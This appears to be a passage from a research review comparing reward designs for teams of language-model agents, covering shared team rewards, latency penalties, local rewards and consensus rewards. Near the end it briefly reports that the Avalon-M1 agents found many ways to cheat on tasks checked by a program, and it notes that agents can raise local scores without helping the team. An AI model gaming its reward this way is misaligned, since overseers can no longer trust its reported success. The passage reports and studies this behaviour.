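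Training on a shared reward did not make the agents more cooperative in general either. In a Stag Hunt with eight agents, the share that chose to hunt together fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents talked more about the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but not more about self-interest. In a public goods game, average contributions rose to 81% of what agents had, collapsed to 31%, and then recovered to about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Teammates always shared one reward during training, so they had no practice cooperating with agents whose rewards differed from their own.

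### Extra terms for collaboration, speed and individual answers

Other designs add more terms to the reward. According to Zarov and colleagues, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward that adds a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty to the team's outcome. Avalon-M1's hiring penalty and deadline serve similar aims, but a latency penalty can reward every minute saved, while the deadline rewards speed only if the team gets more done in time.

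The token cost in s³ does not reward speed directly. A team that solves the task with 8,000 tokens earns about 0.94 whether one agent generates them all or four agents generate 2,000 each at the same time, although the four agents might take only a quarter as long. A designer who cares about waiting time also needs a deadline or a latency penalty.

*Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each agent a local reward for its own part in addition to the team reward. If one agent writes good code but another writes faulty tests for it, the team fails, and a team reward alone scores both agents as failures. With a local reward, the coding agent still gets credit for its work. But the designer has to decide what counts as good work in each role, and an agent may improve its local score without helping the team.

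*COSAC* combines individual correctness and consensus in each agent's reward. If the two count equally and two of three agents answer correctly, the consensus score is two thirds, so the correct agents receive 0.83 and the incorrect one receives 0.33. In s³, all three would receive the same reward, 1 minus the token penalty.

The designs differ more sharply if only one of the three agents is right and the other two agree on a wrong answer. The consensus score in *COSAC* is then zero, while s³ still counts the team as successful. Counting one correct agent as success makes sense in the maze, where an agent that reaches the exit knows it has done so. In the sorting task, a user who received several different lists would need another way to find the correct one. Rewarding consensus encourages the team to settle on an answer, but it also encourages the copying and arguing that Jha and colleagues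 wanted to avoid.

### Is a plain team reward enough?

The sorting experiment shows that a language-model team can learn to cooperate without individual credit. Avalon-M1 suggests that this also works with a larger model and longer tasks, although its fine-tuning, deadline and hiring penalty may have contributed to the result. Zarov and colleagues also cite earlier StarCraft experiments in which agents trained only on a team reward did as well as agents trained with special credit-assignment methods.

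Neither new project compared its reward with a method that estimates individual contributions, such as the marginal credit in SHARP, so the experiments cannot show whether individual credit would have led to faster learning or better results. Jha and colleagues trained only one team per condition, so their error bars show variation between test runs, not between training runs. Zarov and colleagues did not train a single-agent baseline with a matched budget.

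Shared weights probably make a team reward easier to learn from. When one copy finds a useful way to share its number, training changes the model that all the copies use. In Sunehag and colleagues' football example, by contrast, the weaker player could learn never to shoot while its teammate kept scoring. A shared model can still be lazy in some roles or situations, but no copy can remain less skilled than the others. Neither project tested teams of different models that learn separately.

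Both projects also relied mostly on tasks whose results a program could check, and even then Avalon-M1's agents found many ways to cheat. When people cannot easily tell whether a team has succeeded, adding individual credit will not fix the measure of team success.

A team must also succeed sometimes to learn from comparing its attempts. The small model in the sorting task improved from a 1.6% success rate, but the larger one in the maze made little progress without demonstrations. Much more capable models may need less help at the start. Each agent's effect is harder to detect in a larger team. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of attempts to train organisations of nine agents, and say it is unclear whether their method would work with hundreds.
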